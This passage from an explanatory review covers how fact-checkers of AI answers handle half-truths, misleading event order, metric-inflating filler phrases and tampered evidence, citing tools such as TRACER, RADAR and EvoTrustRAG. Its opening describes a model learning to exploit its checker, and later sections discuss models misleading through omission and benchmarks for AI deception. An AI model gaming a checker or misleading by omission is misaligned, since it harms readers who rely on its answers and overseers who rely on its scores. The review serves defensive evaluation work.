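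If the training score and the share of accepted claims that are false both rise from one version to the next, the model is learning to exploit the checker. The auditor also needs to read some whole answers, since a list of extracted claims can't show what the model left out.

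## Misleading answers that pass and evidence that has been tampered with

An answer can mislead without containing a single false claim. Suppose a chatbot summarises a drug trial like this:

> The drug lowered blood pressure. The trial had 400 patients. None of them died.

All three claims are true, so factual precision is 100%. But the answer leaves out that the researchers stopped the trial because patients were developing liver injuries. Without that fact, many readers would conclude that the drug is safe.

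A checker that judges claims one at a time can't detect this omission, because the missing fact isn't one of the claims. Mentioning the liver injuries wouldn't raise the answer's score either. Precision would stay at 100% if the checker confirmed them, but would fall to 75% if the search missed the report that described them.

Omission is one of several ways to mislead with true statements:

| | True statement | What a reader may conclude | What would correct it |
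|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | None of the patients died. | The drug is safe. | The researchers stopped the trial because of liver injuries. |
| Implied cause | Patients took the drug, and their headaches stopped. | The drug cures headaches. | Headaches stopped just as often with a placebo. |
| Selective comparison | The drug lowered blood pressure more than drug B did. | It is the best drug available. | Drugs C and D lowered it further. |
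| Vagueness | Some patients had changes in their liver tests. | The side effects were minor. | Twelve patients had severe liver injuries. |

Researchers have tested checkers much less on misleading answers and tampered evidence than on invented facts. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, found that most concentrate on fabrication.

### Judging claims in the light of the whole answer

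The order of true statements can mislead readers about cause. Suppose a patient developed jaundice after starting a drug. An answer that mentions the jaundice first and the drug second suggests that the drug wasn't to blame. Checking each event separately would not reveal the problem.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes, and on versions that told the same events in a misleading order. They measured how well each checker separated the two, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FActScore got 0.50, and GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary at once, got 0.64.

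Their own checker, DoveScore, verifies each event and also compares the order of events with the source:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order) / (all pairs of events)

The three events in the jaundice story form three pairs, one of them reversed, so its order score is 0.67. DoveScore multiplies this by the share of events that the source supports. It then averages the result with the share of supported descriptions, such as "the trial had 400 patients", weighting each part by its number of facts. The jaundice story contains only events, all of them true, so it scores 0.67 instead of 1.

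DoveScore scored 0.65 on the test, barely better than having the same model, GPT-4o-mini, read the whole text. On the most subtle rearrangements, its score fell to 0.58. GPT-4o-mini is old, and a current model might do much better at both tasks.

Checking order also doesn't help with the original drug answer, which has no order to correct. Comparing the evidence with the full claim again, a step Dey and Collomosse added to repair bad splits, doesn't help either. They list omitted context as a separate, unsolved problem.

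### Searching for what is missing

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits evidence which would make its implied conclusion much less plausible. Their system, TRACER, re-examines a checker's verdicts in five steps, shown here with the drug answer:

1. Separate the evidence already reflected in the claim from the evidence it leaves out.
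2. Infer the conclusion that the claim invites, such as "the drug is safe".
3. List the assumptions behind that conclusion, such as "the trial ran to its planned end".
4. Ask whether the conclusion would become less likely if each assumption were false. If so, look through the omitted evidence for anything that bears on the assumption.
5. Change the verdict if that evidence undermines the conclusion.

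One example is the claim that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". A standard checker accepted it because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies, found that electricity prices had risen faster under the previous president, and changed the verdict to half-true.

The test used 2,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated, of which 406 counted as half-true. HiSS, a checker that splits a claim into smaller ones, recognised 38% of the half-truths by itself and 67% with TRACER. With TRACER, it recognised about 117 more half-truths but also wrongly labelled about 86 more claims half-true. Overall accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, compared with 75% for answering "false" every time.

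The fourth step was meant to limit false alarms. Without it, TRACER was slightly better at finding half-truths but worse across the three labels combined.

TRACER took its evidence from PolitiFact's articles, whose writers had already found the missing facts. A checker of AI answers would lack that advantage. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes it by having its system, RADAR, search a collection of 41,952 documents. One model uses the retrieved passages to argue for the claim, a second looks for context the claim leaves out, and a third gives the verdict.

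RADAR's F1 score on half-truths was 56.5, compared with 34.1 for the checker FIRE and 41.5 for a version of RADAR without the debate. With all of PolitiFact's evidence, RADAR scored 61.1. One claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did, but in 2012, and people were likely to connect the auction with the war that began in 2022. The version without the debate accepted the claim, while RADAR labelled it half-true.

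RADAR's F1 score on half-truths rose from 41.8 with one retrieved passage to 61.5 with twenty, on a sample of 150 claims. An ordinary check may need only a passage that confirms the claim, but detecting a half-truth may also require a fact from another page that changes the claim's meaning.

RADAR can also treat a minor objection as a serious omission and label a true claim half-true. The PolitiFact claims are a poor test of how often this would happen with AI answers, because only 93 of the 2,000 were fully true.

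RADAR doesn't replace ordinary claim checking. In 28 of 50 mistakes examined, it had overlooked a number, date or restriction stated in the claim itself. Checking small claims separately is better suited to catching such details.

Searching for context can also expose a selective comparison. Tang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a politician who takes credit for cutting the national debt by 15% after it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. A debt that started at 100 would have risen to 120 and then fallen to 102, still higher than at the start. A checker would need to search for the debt over the whole term as well as for the cut.

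When an answer summarises a known document, the checker can search that document for what the answer left out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) takes this approach to news previews that are accurate but give a different impression from the full article. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that writes out the missing fact as a sentence, whereas most earlier systems only flagged that something was missing. A human reviewer could check a sentence such as "the trial stopped early because of liver injuries" far more easily than a warning that context is missing.

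### Judging the overall impression

A checker can also consider what someone would believe after reading the whole answer. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, gives its judge a list of facts that the agent was required to disclose. The judge considers whether the answer conflicts with an important truth in a way that could mislead the recipient when they make their next decision. For a drug trial, the list might include serious side effects and the reason the trial ended. Such a list is practical for familiar types of documents, but nobody can write one in advance for every question a chatbot receives.

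The judge also needs a rule for harmless omissions, since every answer leaves something out. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) allows a model to shorten an answer, leave out irrelevant details or openly decline to disclose something. It counts withholding as deception only if there is evidence of an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. A fact-checker has reason to drop the requirement of an attempt, because a patient who wrongly believes a drug is safe is in the same danger whether or not the model meant to mislead.

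Vague wording needs its own test because a splitter may discard a vague sentence before anyone checks it. *DECOR* (2026) has rules for judging whether ambiguity, euphemism or reframing in each piece of information obscures what happened. The phrase "changes in their liver tests" would fail if the patients had severe injuries. These three sets of rules were written to detect deception, and using them in a claim checker is still a proposal.

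### Phrases that raised the score

Adding text with no factual content has raised some automatic factuality scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries and scored the summaries against their sources. Scores from several specialised models, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected real errors.

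GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge consistency directly, was barely affected, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source had been changed to contradict well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

Later studies have mostly tested text that has content, such as the rearranged events in Zheng and colleagues' study and the irrelevant true claims that models can learn during training to add. A checker that extracts only verifiable claims should discard empty phrases, although VeriScore sometimes let meaningless fragments through. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend giving more weight to a text's central content. The importance-weighted recall proposed by Jafari and colleagues does this for facts an answer should include, but nobody has shown that it stops empty phrases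 from raising a score.

### Defences against misleading evidence

Automated fact-checkers are less accurate when claims or documents are written to mislead. In experiments, requiring independent sources and explicitly handling conflicting information have both reduced errors. The evidence for judging sources by reputation is weaker, and simply telling a model to abstain has worked badly.

In the *FinVeriQA* experiment with altered financial documents, checking an answer against the same altered passage missed 65% of the wrong answers, while checking it against an independent source missed 23%. It is hard to know which sources are independent, because many pages can repeat the same false account.

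When pages disagree about a fact, EvoTrustRAG, a question-answering system built by Nie and colleagues, hides the disputed value and compares the reasons each page gives for it. If every page supporting one value relies on the same event, with the same people, date and explanation, the system treats the pages as weak confirmation of each other. It also tests whether the value fits other facts in the search results. In the hardest test of coordinated tampering, the error rate fell from 31.2% to 16.0%.

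This works only if some accurate evidence remains. If every retrieved page gives the same false account, the checker has no conflict to detect and cannot recover the truth from those pages. It would need a source outside the search results, such as the original trial record.

EvoTrustRAG separates outdated facts from current ones and can set a suspicious value aside for review. If an unresolved conflict matters to the question, a separate program rejects any answer that relies on one side without mentioning the conflict. On ordinary conflicting evidence, the system's average accuracy was 81.4%, slightly higher than the best rival's 80.2%, while a plain system reached 68.4%. However, EvoTrustRAG covered fewer of the questions than that rival, at 83% against 90%.

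A checker can avoid some errors by declining to give a verdict on doubtful evidence, but only if it detects that the evidence is doubtful. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on questions with misleading passages. Of the 2,350 answers they gave instead of abstaining, 59.6% repeated the false information and only 4.3% were correct. A rule enforced by a program, like the one in EvoTrustRAG, doesn't depend on the model detecting the problem.

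Models that trust retrieved evidence can be misled by it. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models misleading passages about questions they had answered correctly without help. False passages led them to the wrong answer 75% of the time, and true passages that didn't apply to the question did so 29% of the time. A checker therefore needs to confirm that a passage is relevant as well as accurate. For example, a true report that a drug caused no liver injuries in healthy volunteers doesn't settle whether it is safe for patients with high blood pressure.

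These results complicate the advice that a verifier should rely on its evidence and not its memory. Its memory can contain the generator's misconceptions, but it can also reveal that a document is wrong. One option is to ask the verifier for one verdict with the passage and one without it, and send a person the claims on which the verdicts differ. This is a proposal, and it is unknown how many extra false alarms it would cause.

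**Tracing sources.** The precautions against AI-written pages, such as finding the original record, also make sense against tampered evidence. A checker can keep a copy of each page so that later changes are visible. The effect of these steps is largely unmeasured, and source ratings made little difference in the tests by Ge and colleagues.

Builders tend to tune a defence to the examples they have, so it may do worse on unseen ones. Tang, Wang and Tung tested TRACER on claims from 2020 to 2025 and excluded claims with the same dates from its training data. This is better than a random split, but many of the claims were older than the language models in the test, which could have learned PolitiFact's verdicts during training.

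RADAR did much worse on AVeriTeC, a separate set of real-world claims. With the same prompts, its F1 score on the category closest to half-truths was 23.8, down from 56.5 on PolitiFact's claims. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because that category also includes claims with conflicting evidence. RADAR still beat the two rival systems, which scored 19.4 and 7.3.
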